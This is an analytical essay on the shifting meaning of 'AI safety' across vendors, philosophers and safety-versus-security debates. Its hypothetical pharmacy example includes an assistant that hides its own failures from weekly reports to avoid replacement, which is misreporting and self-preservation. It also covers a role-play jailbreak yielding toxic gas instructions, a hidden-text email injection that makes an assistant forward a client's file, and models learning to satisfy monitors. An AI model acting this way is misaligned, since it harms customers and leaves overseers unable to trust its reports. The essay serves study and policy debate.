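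In March 2024, Microsoft extended its jailbreak detector to cover instructions hidden in documents and renamed it Prompt Shields. The same announcement included the groundedness check, automated tests of how easily an application produces harmful content, and reports on users who repeatedly send harmful requests. Prompt Shields moved from trial to general availability (GA) that September. *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields GA* (Shao, 2024) presented it as a defence against two kinds of attack. Microsoft called it "a robust AI security feature", though it was part of a product with "Safety" in its name. Microsoft's examples of its use were mostly about content. In one, a company that generates marketing copy uses it to block requests for hate speech.

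Later name changes have more to do with Microsoft's naming habits than with AI. *Foundry Gets New Name, Anthropic Models* (DeMichillie, January 2026) reports that the company renamed its AI development platform from Azure AI Foundry to Microsoft Foundry. A banner on Microsoft's *Enhance AI security with Azure Prompt Shields and Azure AI Content Safety* gives the filter's new name as "Content Safety in Foundry Control Plane".

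Microsoft now sells the whole collection as Foundry Safety, which "brings together Microsoft's AI safety capabilities". It includes the filters, the shields, the copyright and groundedness checks, "red teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and controls that compare an agent's actions with rules set by the customer. The harm filter still has the four categories of May 2023. Microsoft has kept the moderator's tool almost as it was and added a growing number of other tools, and the phrase "AI safety" now refers to all of them. AI did the checking in the first notice, but the current sales page mainly offers tools for checking AI.

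### Cisco: two lists and one product

Cisco started from network security and arrived at a similar collection with the help of Robust Intelligence, a startup that tested and protected AI models. Robust Intelligence's *AI Security and Safety Taxonomy* defined AI security as protecting sensitive data and computing resources from unauthorised access or attack. It defined AI safety as preventing harm from the unintended consequences of an application, which is close to the definition of an accident in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The company then observed that both "present business risk", which could be financial, legal or reputational, and offered one platform for both. This approach is sensible for a company that buys a chatbot, but it groups safety with security because of the buyer's losses rather than injuries to other people.

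Cisco announced on 26 August 2024 that it was buying Robust Intelligence (date inferred from SiliconANGLE's *Cisco snaps up AI model and data security startup Robust Intelligence*, 2024), and completed the purchase on 24 September. In its post about the deal, Cisco (2024) explained the purchase entirely in terms of security. The post never uses the word "safety", although its list of risks includes "unintentional model outcomes", which Robust Intelligence had defined as a safety issue.

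The word "safety" was back by 15 January 2025, when Cisco launched AI Defense. Cisco (2025) told customers that they needed "a common layer of safety and security" for every user and application. The product was meant to find AI programs that staff were using without permission, test models for toxic output, block prompt injection and stop leaks of confidential data like the pharmacy's pasted source code.

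Cisco's *AI Security and Safety Taxonomy* repeats the startup's definitions almost word for word and applies them in a long table that labels each threat as privacy, security, safety or relevancy. Twelve threats are labeled safety, including hate speech, self-harm, scams, disinformation and profanity ("blasphemous or obscene language"). The definition of safety fits some of them badly. For example, Cisco defines disinformation as false information "intended to mislead", so it can hardly be an unintended consequence for the person who spreads it.

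The table also links each threat to lists that security professionals use, including one from OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks common software weaknesses. Cisco links all twelve safety threats to the same OWASP entry, prompt injection, so a chatbot's unprovoked swearing appears in the table as the result of an attack. This is probably because the OWASP list had no entry for bad language. Cisco also labels several of the twelve, including profanity, "reputational harm", a term from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI.

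Cisco replaced this scheme on 16 December 2025, as reported in Axios' *Cisco lays out new framework for securing AI* (2025). The new definition of AI safety is far more ambitious. Cisco wants AI systems to behave ethically, reliably, fairly and transparently, and in line with human values. It dates modern discussion of the subject to the mid-2010s. The part of the framework titled "AI Safety", though, is a list of 25 kinds of harmful content in five groups:

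- cyberattacks (2 kinds, such as malicious code)
- "safety harms and toxicity" (16 kinds)
- false information and unauthorised professional advice (4 kinds)
- intellectual property (2 kinds)
- privacy (1 kind)

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the category on the list closest to the catastrophic-risk sense, are in the same group of sixteen as profanity and animal abuse. The definition would cover the pharmacy's dishonest weekly report, since an assistant that hides its failures is neither transparent nor reliable, but the nearest categories on the list are misinformation and "scams and deception".

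Cisco labelled false answers "relevancy" in the earlier table, but the new version puts them under safety, next to a category for unauthorised medical advice. Cisco also lists contracts, internal manuals and passwords under safety, as part of intellectual property. It still distinguishes safety from security, but now counts part of data-leak prevention as safety.

Cisco had a commercial reason to include content safety in its framework. It compared the framework with earlier ones and found that neither the OWASP lists nor MITRE ATLAS covered "content safety". Cisco chose the seven areas of comparison, and only its own framework earned a full "yes" in all of them. Cisco also makes the practical argument that an attacker may use a jailbreak to obtain hate speech, so a company should test whether each kind of attack can produce each kind of content. That argument is sound whatever one thinks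 of the names. Cisco shortens the title "Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework" to "AI Security Framework", which omits "safety".

Cisco's data sheet for AI Defense, updated on 21 May 2026, counts privacy, security and safety tests separately. The product tests a model with more than 45 prompt-injection techniques and against more than 30 data privacy categories, 20 security targets and 50 safety categories. While the model is running, the security controls block attacks, and the privacy controls look for card numbers, health records and source code. The safety controls block content that is toxic or could cause "financial, societal, reputational, and user" harm. An embarrassing reply can therefore count as a safety failure even if it injures nobody. In the engineering sense of safety, it would count only if a company's reputation were treated as property.

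Cisco sells AI Defense in three packages, none of which offers safety alone. The packages differ in whether they include testing, live protection or scanning of third-party components, and each kind of test and each live filter covers both safety and security. Cisco has also marketed the two together, with its president, Jeetu Patel, calling "safety and security" prerequisites for adopting AI. In one sentence of a joint post with the organisers of an AI standard, Chang, Anderson and colleagues place "swearing chatbots" and agents that delete a company's code at two ends of a range of AI risks.

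The data sheet also uses some terms from alignment research. Cisco promises to detect and block "deceptive or misaligned behaviors" in agents, in a list that includes unauthorised use of tools. The data sheet does not explain how the software would recognise deception.

The pharmacy could now take its six failures to either company:

| Failure | What Microsoft offers | Where Cisco puts it |
|---|---|---|
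| Insult | Harm filter, under "hate" | Safety |
| Toxic gas instructions | Prompt Shields for the jailbreak; harm filter for the answer | Security for the jailbreak; safety for the answer |
| Forwarded file | Prompt Shields; checks on the agent's tools | Security |
| Pasted source code | Purview, a separate product for sensitive information | Privacy |
| Wrong dose | Groundedness check | Relevancy at first; safety from December 2025 |
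| Concealed failures | Agent controls, if the pharmacy can write a suitable rule | Agent protection, as deceptive behaviour |

Both companies sell something for every row, but what they offer for the last row is much the weakest. A rule can forbid an agent to delete a complaint, but it is harder to write a rule against leaving one out of a summary, because good summaries also leave things out.

### Smaller cases

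In December 2023, Meta released Llama Guard, a language model that labels a user's message or a chatbot's reply "safe" or "unsafe" according to a list of forbidden subjects. The first version listed six, including violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons and self-harm. Meta published it in a collection of "trust and safety" tools for developers, thus applying the content moderators' term to a product that also fit the content sense of "AI safety".

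MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes standard tests for AI, dropped the word "safety" from the name of its chatbot benchmark in 2024. The trial version, released in April as the "AI Safety" benchmark, measured how often chatbots gave unacceptable answers about subjects such as violent crime, hate and suicide. The full version, released in December as AILuminate, covers much the same subjects, but MLCommons now describes it as a test of "risk and reliability".

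The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, ran an "AI Safety Initiative" that was at first mostly a security project. Huang (2024), who co-chaired two of the initiative's four working groups, wrote in *AI Safety vs. AI Security: Navigating the Commonality and Differences* that its first publications would be about AI security and that safety would be added in the long term. The post distinguishes the two, describing security as the protection of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and including human extinction and an imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips in its discussion of safety. Huang explains that security came first because it had well-established terms and categories, while AI safety had none that people shared. Security specialists would also naturally begin with what they knew.

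Google moved 90 percent of its Responsible Innovation team, an AI ethics group, into Trust and Safety, according to Albergotti, who cites what a spokesman told *Wired*. The move put staff who had worked on AI ethics in the department that polices content, so one department could speak for both subjects. It is unclear from this account whether the team's work changed.

### Sellers who say "security"

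Vendors use both "safety" and "security", and the same company may use either word for the same tool. Microsoft's guidance for administrators describes prompt injection, leaks of sensitive data and misuse of models as "unique security challenges". It recommends the Foundry filters and two products from Microsoft's security business, Defender and Purview. Yet the sales page for developers lists Prompt Shields, one of those filters, among Microsoft's AI safety tools. The wording may differ simply because each description suits the department that would pay for the tool.

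Cisco also favours the word "security" in its latest overview of AI Defense, updated on 21 September 2026. It calls the whole product "comprehensive security for agents and AI applications" and uses "safety" only three times in the main text, once in the name of the framework and twice paired with "security". The filters still cover toxicity and hate speech, which Cisco lists in the same sentence as prompt injection and leaks of sensitive data.

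## The case for one broad term

Microsoft and Cisco put insults, leaks and wrong answers under one heading largely because the same customer has to worry about all of them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend an even wider heading because they think it would help researchers and governments prevent more harm. Under their "Safety Conception", a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems, regardless of how large those harms are or when they occur. This includes work on biased algorithms, superintelligence and content filters, which they list among the ways to reduce harm once a model is in use.

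### The argument from purpose

Harding and Kirk-Giannini first try to show that the field does not already use "AI safety" in this broad sense. They borrow the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between a *manifest* concept, which people believe they are applying, and an *operative* concept, which actually determines how they use a word. An office manager may believe that "urgent" means "due today" but use it for anything the director has asked for. On this account, many AI safety researchers believe that their field covers all harm from AI but use the name mainly for catastrophic risks from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this narrower usage the Catastrophic Conception. A second rival to the broad sense, the Engineering Conception, includes only work that uses the methods of safety engineering.

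Their evidence is a set of quotations. The founders of the Alignment Forum, for example, give the danger of powerful misaligned AI as their main reason for creating it. Wikipedia's article on AI safety starts with accidents, misuse and other harms in general, then adds that the field is "particularly concerned" with existential risks. The quotations show that the narrow usage exists, but not how common it is, and several of them treat one kind of harm as the most important without excluding others from the field.

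Harding and Kirk-Giannini then turn from what the phrase means to what it ought to mean, a method philosophers call conceptual engineering. They want the concept to explain what the field's central research programmes have in common and to help reduce the harm that AI causes.

On the first purpose, they point out that most technical work in AI safety consists of experiments on existing models, and that its methods apply to small harms as well as large ones. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained them. A definition confined to future catastrophes would split up the study of that single cause. The Engineering Conception leaves out philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would have reason to seek power, which is central to the field but isn't engineering. Any definition wider than their own would let in projects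 that don't aim to prevent harm, and they see nothing that those projects would all have in common with the rest of the field.

This works well for the pharmacy's insult and its toxic gas, because both trace back to the training text. The pasted source code and the dishonest weekly report have no such common cause, and work on them shares only the aim of preventing harm. A shared aim may be enough to justify one term, since public health covers both vaccines and seat belts, but it gives researchers less reason to read one another's papers.

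For the second purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first ranks projects by how much harm they can be expected to prevent, and governments consult its experts on the same basis. The second counts only catastrophic harms from future systems. The third counts every harm but accepts only engineering methods. The second and third would pass over some useful projects and experts, so Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect them to prevent less harm than the first.

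Harding and Kirk-Giannini also argue that the Catastrophic Conception would make membership in the field depend partly on a researcher's beliefs. Under this definition, a researcher who experiments on today's models has to argue that the results will carry over to future ones. Two people could run much the same experiment, and only the one who already worried about catastrophe would bother to add that argument. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also fear that a narrow definition would help developers talk about distant dangers while resisting effective regulation.

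The comparison of the three communities is less convincing than the point about gatekeeping, because its assumptions nearly decide the result. Harding and Kirk-Giannini stipulate that the first community chooses projects on their merits, but a real community with a broad name might choose whatever is easy to measure or sell. They also judge the second community by its effect on all harms, including those it never meant to prevent. Specialising does no damage if someone else deals with the other harms, so they also need to show that the narrow name causes people to neglect them. This is plausible in politics, where a minister who asks for "AI safety experts" may get only one kind, but they offer only arguments for it, not measurements.

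They argue against any attempt to set up a separate discipline for existential risk, so a new name for work on extinction, such as "existential safety", would not satisfy them either. They want researchers on social and catastrophic harms to publish in the same places, AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and funders to support work that doesn't mention catastrophe.

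### What the two groups could learn from each other

Part of the case for merging the groups comes from the mathematics of alignment. Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, describe a result by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. Suppose a person cares about several independent things, and a system maximises a score that covers only some of them. Under mild assumptions, the system will eventually make the person's situation arbitrarily bad, because it keeps giving up the things outside the score to get more of the things inside it. This is a standard reason to fear a powerful AI with a badly chosen goal.

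At the workshop, held at Stanford in November 2023, Hadfield-Menell reinterpreted the same mathematics by supposing that each of the *n* things matters to a different person. Anyone whose concern the designers leave out then ends up worse off, as well as missing the benefits. If the pharmacy rewarded its assistant only for fast replies and sales, the assistant would sacrifice the care homes' privacy, among other things. Some of the audience doubted how well the result applies to real systems, in which people's interests are often connected. Even if it applies perfectly, it is a reason to consult more people about what a system should do, which a specialised field could also do.

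A small experiment from the same workshop combined the two traditions by using an alignment method to work on a question ethicists had been asking, about whose values a model should follow. The method trains a model to follow a written list of principles, which Anthropic's own researchers had always drawn up. For this project, a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans voted on principles and proposed new ones. The resulting model performed as well as one trained on the company's list and showed slightly less bias.

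Research that combines AI ethics and AI safety is rare. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers, about half from two AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety research. They used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' ideas. The model categorized 95.4 percent of the papers as "disengagement" and only 59 papers as serious attempts at bridging. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), more than 80 percent of research collaborations stay within one field, and the links between the fields depend on a handful of authors.

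The 95.4 percent figure is less serious than it sounds, because a paper gets the lowest score for engagement simply by not mentioning the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but an author testing an image classifier may have no reason to mention the other field. They also find that the fields share several concerns, including transparency and weak governance, which supports Harding and Kirk-Giannini's view that the subjects are continuous. However, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that groups can share a conference and still talk past each other, and the same could happen to groups that share a name.

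### Rights, democracy and the British institute

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson made a more political case for breadth in "AI Safety on Whose Terms?", published in *Science* in July 2023. They wrote that people who face no restraint use advanced digital technologies to "pursue power and profit", which harms human rights, fairness in society and democracy. They argued that AI safety must include protecting those values. Lazar's *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* summarizes the article as an argument against a narrow technical approach. A "sociotechnical" approach studies the AI system together with the people and institutions around it. For the pharmacy's wrong dose, it would examine both the model's error and why the pharmacy let an assistant answer such questions without a pharmacist.

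A 2023 report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, also called for an "expansive" official definition of AI safety (quoted in Fearnley and Habli, 2025, *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*). The report's categories included accidents and misuse, but also damage to democratic institutions and poor working conditions for the people who help build AI.

Lazar and Nelson's position differs slightly from Harding and Kirk-Giannini's. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count the concentration of power and distortions of democracy as harms, but they hold that many questions about power and legitimacy are not really about reducing harm and leave those to other fields. A city might, for example, allocate school places using an accurate, harmless AI system that no voter had approved. Lazar and Nelson's reasoning suggests that this could be a safety problem, but under the Safety Conception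 it would probably be a problem of another kind.

In March 2024, Nelson also told Albergotti that the people who wanted a narrow meaning of "AI safety" were the ones changing it. She said that the UK AI Safety Institute, announced in autumn 2023, had tried to restrict a broad field to technical issues with future advanced AI. She contrasted this with a speech that Kamala Harris, then US vice president, gave at the time of Britain's AI Safety Summit that November. *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (Chen, 2023) reports that Harris called for attention to "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats to individuals and communities. Nelson said the American approach included issues such as consumer fraud against older people and the surveillance of workers.

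Some observers of the summit shared Nelson's impression. A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber complained that the summit's idea of safety ignored people who had already lost benefits or asylum claims because of faulty AI. This criticism only partly fits the institute's founding documents. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists four priorities for testing: abilities that criminals could misuse, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. The second includes privacy harms, biased output and systemic discrimination. The document also puts "both AI safety and security" in scope, more than a year before the institute changed its name. The government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* also promised work on risks ranging from bias to humanity losing control.

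The government did narrow the range of AI systems. The institute was to concentrate on the most advanced AI, present and future, so an older, simpler program that monitors warehouse staff would fall outside its main work, however much harm it did. Nelson was right that the British approach was narrower than the American one, but she overstated how much it left out.

Her other claim, that AI safety was broad from the start, is harder to defend if she means the phrase rather than the work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who also want the broad usage, write that the Catastrophic Conception is as old as the words "AI safety". But early usage was not purely about catastrophe, since Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's list of failures includes an abusive chatbot. This dispute matters little for Harding and Kirk-Giannini, because a phrase that began with a narrow meaning might still be more useful with a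 wide one.

### The strategic argument

People unconvinced by these philosophical arguments could still want a shared name because it is useful. Sharkey (2017), in *An intervention to shape policy dialogue, communication, and AI research norms*, advised people worried about extinction to talk less about "AI risk" and more about "AI accidents". A racist algorithm, a household robot that cooks the cat and a misaligned superintelligence would then all be accidents of different sizes. Sceptics could agree that accidents happen and argue only about how large they might become. A civil servant who would be embarrassed to bring up extinction in a meeting could instead bring up accidents, a topic that would already include the largest ones.

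When readers discussed the proposal online, one warned that computer science departments would relabel their ordinary work to get safety money, as chemists had done with "nanotech" in the 2000s. The same reader wondered whether a student who opened a journal of AI safety should expect "robot mishaps or the alignment problem". Another called the new wording a way to defend a modest claim about accidents while promoting a far more specific theory about superintelligence.

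Sharkey replied that the outcome to avoid was too little money for AGI safety. Sharkey argued that many people disliked that subject, so money was more likely to "overflow" into it from work on ordinary AI if both belonged to one category. Sharkey also doubted that the term "AI safety" would ever be attractive enough for misdirected money to become a big problem. That was five years before ChatGPT, and companies have since found the term attractive enough to use for profanity filters.

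A broad name could also attract more people to the field. If Harding and Kirk-Giannini are right about gatekeeping, a narrow name discourages capable people who have no opinion about extinction. Some of them might join a field open to anyone who could reduce harm, and later find that their skills applied to larger dangers.

A shared term may help people work together even if they don't agree on its meaning. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, calls AI safety a "boundary object", a sociologist's term for something that several groups can use together while each understands it differently. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered civil rights, disruption to jobs and biological weapons, and officials concerned with any of these could support it as a safety measure. The disadvantage is that people who have to apply the term can reach different conclusions about what is safe. Wang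 observes that a model could pass the safety test in a proposed Californian law, which mainly concerned mass casualties and huge financial losses, but fail the one in the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which also covered discrimination.

Supporters of the strategic argument and supporters of the philosophical one could campaign for the same broad term while expecting it to move resources in opposite directions. Sharkey hoped that a shared category would move money from present problems to future ones. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want every project to compete on its merits, and they suspect that work on catastrophes will not come out ahead.

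### Does a data leak count?

The Safety Conception easily covers five of the pharmacy's six failures. The pasted source code is harder to fit because the company is the main victim, but the definition does not limit victims to members of the public. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count the use of artists' work as training data without their consent among the harms of AI, so the loss of valuable code should count too. Without the assistant, the programmer would have had no reason to paste the code, so the harm results from deploying an AI system.

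But the same data-leak software might also stop the programmer from posting the code on a public forum. A tool that scans everything leaving the company is meant to prevent leaks in general, not just leaks to the assistant. If a tool's purpose determines whether it counts as AI safety, then a tool that blocks this paste counts only if it was built for chatbots. This is an odd result, though most definitions have odd results in borderline cases.

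A defender of the broad term can accept that data-leak prevention counts as AI safety and say that little follows. Nobody has to spend money on it as a result, and a child's overdose will still matter more than a company's code. This answer is hard to square with Harding and Kirk-Giannini's own view, since they insist that a field's boundaries affect who gets heard and what gets done. If being counted as part of the field helps researchers on bias, it presumably helps sellers of data-leak tools too. The best reply is probably that exclusion has a greater effect than inclusion, because people in a field ignore excluded work without considering its merits but only give included work a hearing.

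The definition does exclude some things. Preventing the next wrong dose is AI safety, but helping the parent get compensation for the last one is a matter of justice, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini treat as a different goal. They also exclude work on using AI to make people's lives better rather than less dangerous.

### Setting priorities

After the 2023 summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the governments' declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". Fearnley and Habli take no side on whether the wider meaning is an improvement, but they warn that the term could become too broad to put into practice.

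Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that the definition only decides what belongs to the field, and that expected harm reduction should decide what comes first. Ranking projects this way is difficult. Suppose one project would prevent half of the 20 deaths caused by chatbots' dosage errors, saving ten lives. Another would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. With eight billion people alive, that would save eight lives on average, so the dosage project comes first. If the second project instead lowers the chance by one in a hundred million, it would save 80 lives on average and easily come first. Nobody can estimate such a chance to within a factor of ten, and some people would also count future generations, which would change the result again.

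So the broad definition helps little with the hardest choice. Its defenders can fairly reply that a narrow definition is no better, because it settles that choice in advance without any estimate. Fearnley and Habli see another advantage in breadth, because when "safety" could mean many things, developers have to state which harms they considered, for whom they reduced them, and what they gave up in return. That would help in a formal safety review, where a reviewer can insist on an answer, but no reviewer does this for a sales page.

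Some critics fear that work on preventing catastrophe would lose its place in a broad field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would lose only its automatic priority. They guess that this work would not come first, but their definition does not depend on that guess. Someone who thinks extinction is fairly likely could accept the Safety Conception and still spend nearly the whole budget on preventing extinction.

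## The case for separate names

Harding and Kirk-Giannini would let work on biased algorithms and work on extinction compete under one name. Yudkowsky, who founded the institute that became MIRI, thinks problems this different need different names. In March 2024, he told Albergotti that people want one name for "having AIs not kill everyone" and another for getting banks' AI systems to make fair loans. Other critics of the broad term care more about separating accidents from attacks, or about what customers and the public take "safety" to mean, so a new name that satisfies one group may not help the others.

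### Extinction and bank loans

Yudkowsky's reason is that it is "usually wiser to think about different problems differently". A bank that suspects its AI of unfairness can compare decisions about different groups of applicants, correct the system, compensate the people it wrongly refused, and try again if the correction fails. People who work on extinction can't learn from repeated cases, so they have to reason from theory and from weaker systems, and they may make large sacrifices to avoid a single failure. The loan example does show a difference in method, but both kinds of work can still need the same tools. For example, a test of whether a model hides information from its supervisors might also interest the bank's auditors.

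Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, gave Albergotti the simpler advice to name the specific concern, so that people worried about deepfakes (faked pictures or recordings of real people) would talk about deepfakes. This would suit the pharmacy, whose directors would learn more from "the assistant gave a child's parent the adult dose" than from "we had an AI safety incident". It is less helpful to a funder or a university that needs a name for a whole programme. Aguirre's own institute uses a general term, "AI existential safety", for the research it supports. Aguirre also guessed that the word "safety" might already cover as much as it ever would, but 21 months later Cisco published its list of 25 kinds of harmful content under the title "AI Safety".

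Albergotti adds that the US agency for workplace safety, which protects workers from physical harm, would struggle if it also had to prevent discrimination, retrain people who lose their jobs and cut carbon emissions. This comparison is a good reason not to give one agency all of AI's problems, but a weaker reason to change the word, because a government could divide "AI safety" among several agencies and let each hire its own specialists.

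### Accidents and attacks

Engineers have long distinguished safety from security, and Lin and colleagues want AI researchers to do the same. They call an AI system safe if it avoids unintended harm to people, institutions or its surroundings, even when its goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. They define a secure system as one that withstands intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations, which means keeping its information confidential, preventing unauthorised changes and staying available to the people who need it.

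They illustrate the difference with a message from Alice to Bob. If the line is noisy, Alice can calculate a short number, called a checksum, from the message and send both. Bob repeats the calculation, and if noise has changed the message, his number will probably not match. Even a checksum that is very good at catching noise doesn't stop Eve, who knows how to calculate it and can intercept the message, rewrite it and attach a new checksum. To stop her, Alice needs a code that depends on both the message and a secret key she shares with Bob, because Eve can't produce the right code without the key.

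Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, find that the two traditions also differ in what they protect and how they judge success:

| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| What needs protection | People and surroundings, from the system | The system, from attackers |
| Usual threat | Faults and accidents | Opponents who change their methods |
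| Expertise | Understanding the eventual harm, including its social setting | Thinking like an attacker |
| Test of success | Good results on average | Good results in the worst case |

The last row has a mathematical form. Let *L*(*θ*, *x*) be the harm that results when a model with settings *θ* receives the input *x*. Developers who want to prevent accidents look for the settings that minimise the average of *L* over the inputs that users are likely to send. Developers who expect an attack want the smallest possible worst case:

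min over *θ* of [ max over *x* of *L*(*θ*, *x*) ]

Here the attacker chooses *x*. If one message in a million makes the pharmacy's assistant give a dangerous answer, and customers send 100,000 messages a month, an accident should happen about once every ten months. An attacker who discovers the wording of such a message can cause the same failure every time.

Whether a filter looks useful depends on the test. Qi and colleagues object when people dismiss filters and refusal training as worthless because someone has found a jailbreak. These measures still reduce accidental harm. Qi and colleagues also defend research on jailbreaks against critics who point out that a jailbroken chatbot's bomb instructions are naive and impractical. To a security specialist, a safeguard has failed once an attacker gets past it, even if the instructions are useless. Practice on today's safeguards may also help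 when models know more.

The two goals can also conflict. Developers can train a model on examples of attacks to make it more resistant, but this sometimes makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs. The pharmacy might end up with an assistant that resists more hidden instructions but gets more doses wrong. A combined safety score could hide this tradeoff, which is a practical reason to measure the two properties separately.

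Qi and colleagues have some evidence that people forget security when a rule mentions only safety. The US Food and Drug Administration already required makers of medical devices to manage safety risks, but in 2014 it had to issue guidance to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and a law followed in 2022. A US National Science Foundation research programme on safe learning systems excluded work on defending those systems against adversaries. An academic who asks officials for "AI safety" rules, assuming the phrase includes attacks, could get rules that leave attacks out.

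Their count of words in Meta's Llama 2 paper is less convincing. They found 299 uses of "safety" and five of "security", none of them about attacks on AI. Meta could have discussed attacks under "safety", so the count mainly measures vocabulary.

Separate terms can also help in negotiations. American officials often found it easier to share nuclear safety techniques with other countries than nuclear security techniques, since information about security can expose a country's weak points. They had to specify which they meant, especially in Chinese and Russian, which each have only one word for both. Qi and colleagues don't conclude that the two fields should separate, though. They want risk managers to state both goals explicitly, whichever definitions they prefer, and someone who uses "AI safety" broadly could do that too.

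Separate procedures may still be necessary. *When it comes to AI incidents* describes friction over the OECD's common form for reporting AI incidents. Cybersecurity specialists who join product-safety projects become frustrated that their colleagues pay too little attention to attackers. When those specialists ask for detailed attack records, they can make the form worse for incidents that involve human rights or a faulty robot. The paper points out that a leaf of lettuce can kill someone even if nobody has attacked the food supply.

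The contributors suggest either adding questions that apply only to security incidents or sending those incidents through a parallel process. Both solutions depend on somebody recognising an attack. The contributors admit it is often unclear whether an incident has revealed a weakness attackers could use, so they want a clear way to pass cases from safety staff to security staff. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) makes the same distinction in its own research. It covers safety and rights incidents and excludes those in which outsiders compromise a system, though it acknowledges that the two can be related. Passing a case to security staff doesn't settle how to handle it. *Position* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2024) describes a growing disconnect between AI security and the established ways of disclosing software flaws.

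### The line between them at the pharmacy

Intent is a good way to sort some of the pharmacy's failures. The adult dose for the child was a safety failure because nobody wanted it, and ordinary testing should make such failures rarer. The email with white text was a security failure because its sender wanted the care home's file, and the pharmacy has to expect the sender to try again with different wording.

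The toxic gas case is harder to classify. The person who spent an evening on the role-play might be a poisoner, a bored teenager or a novelist who didn't know the assistant was supposed to refuse. The pharmacy has only the conversation, which could be identical in all three cases. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are ambiguous and mention people who send a chatbot hostile messages out of curiosity or for amusement. The classification could have legal consequences. Qi and colleagues think an American company with no safeguards could be liable for the resulting harm, but one with good safeguards might escape liability if a user deliberately got around them.

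Lin and colleagues partly avoid the problem by separating two faults in the conversation. A chatbot's readiness to produce harmful instructions is a safety problem, and a user's ability to bypass its safeguards is a security problem. This is a sensible way to assign repairs, but it means the safety team and the security team both have to work on the same conversation.

The forwarded file is also a less clear case than it first appears. The thief acted deliberately, but could succeed only because the assistant treated a stranger's text as an instruction from the pharmacy. Lin and colleagues accept that attackers can exploit this kind of safety flaw, and give an overly trusting model as an example. If a harmless newsletter had ended with "forward this to a friend", and the assistant had sent it on with the care home's file attached, there would have been no attacker, yet the same limit on outgoing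 email would have prevented both leaks. Knowing that the thief acted deliberately helps the pharmacy decide whether to expect another attempt, but it doesn't identify the fault in the model.

Intent is least helpful in classifying the dishonest weekly report. Lin and colleagues put misaligned objectives under safety, along with software bugs and other failures that involve no malice. But an assistant that leaves out its own failures to avoid replacement is interfering with the evidence that managers use to check it. If managers only sample its reports and calculate how often it is honest, they are like Bob trusting a checksum that Eve could have recalculated. They need records that the assistant can't alter, and they need to plan for the worst case.

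In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) do treat such behaviour as a security matter. They asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts to rank possible projects. The study of "AI self-attacks", in which an advanced system attacks the computers it runs on, ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness. Some of the authors work for companies that sell security testing or software for overseeing AI agents, so they could profit if readers follow their advice. They disclose this, and RAND, the research organisation that employs several of the others, arranged an independent review. Their argument, which doesn't depend on the ranking, is that a system that can work around a safeguard calls for the methods people use against intruders.

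A better test might be whether the source of harm adapts to the defences, rather than whether anyone intends harm. Noise on a telephone line doesn't adapt to a checksum, but Eve does. A model might learn during training to satisfy its monitors without becoming honest, whether or not it has intentions. On this test, the weekly report would belong with the stolen file, and the wrong dose would remain an accident.

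Distinguishing safety from security is useful for choosing methods, but it would not give Yudkowsky the separation he asked for, between small harms and extinction. Safety could cover both an unfair loan and a catastrophe caused by an untested system, since both could be accidents, and security would cover both a stolen customer file and a superintelligence that evades its guards.

### False reassurance and annoying refusals

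Some critics worry more about people who see the word "safe" on a product than about researchers. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) warns that using established safety and security terms without the rigour they imply may give people a false sense of assurance. This could easily happen at the pharmacy. Microsoft's harm filter would probably label a polite reply with the wrong dose "Safe", because it looks only for offensive or dangerous language. A busy manager who saw that label might think somebody had checked the dose.

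In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, a writer with the username Yitz made a related complaint about image generators and language models. *Public-facing Censorship Is Safety Theater* (Yitz, 2022) appeared on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites popular with people who worry about extinction from AI. Yitz argued that a model that can still produce a harmful result isn't aligned, even if the company hides that result from the user. Hiding it makes the model appear safer than it is, and may leave serious bugs unnoticed because nobody outside the company can see them.

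Yitz also worried about the reputation of people working to prevent catastrophe. A company blocks a harmless request and tells the user this is for safety, when it mainly wants to avoid a lawsuit or bad publicity. Annoyed users then dismiss AI safety as a whole, including its warnings about extinction. Yitz advised companies to admit when they were protecting themselves, and asked researchers to use more specialised names for different kinds of safety work.

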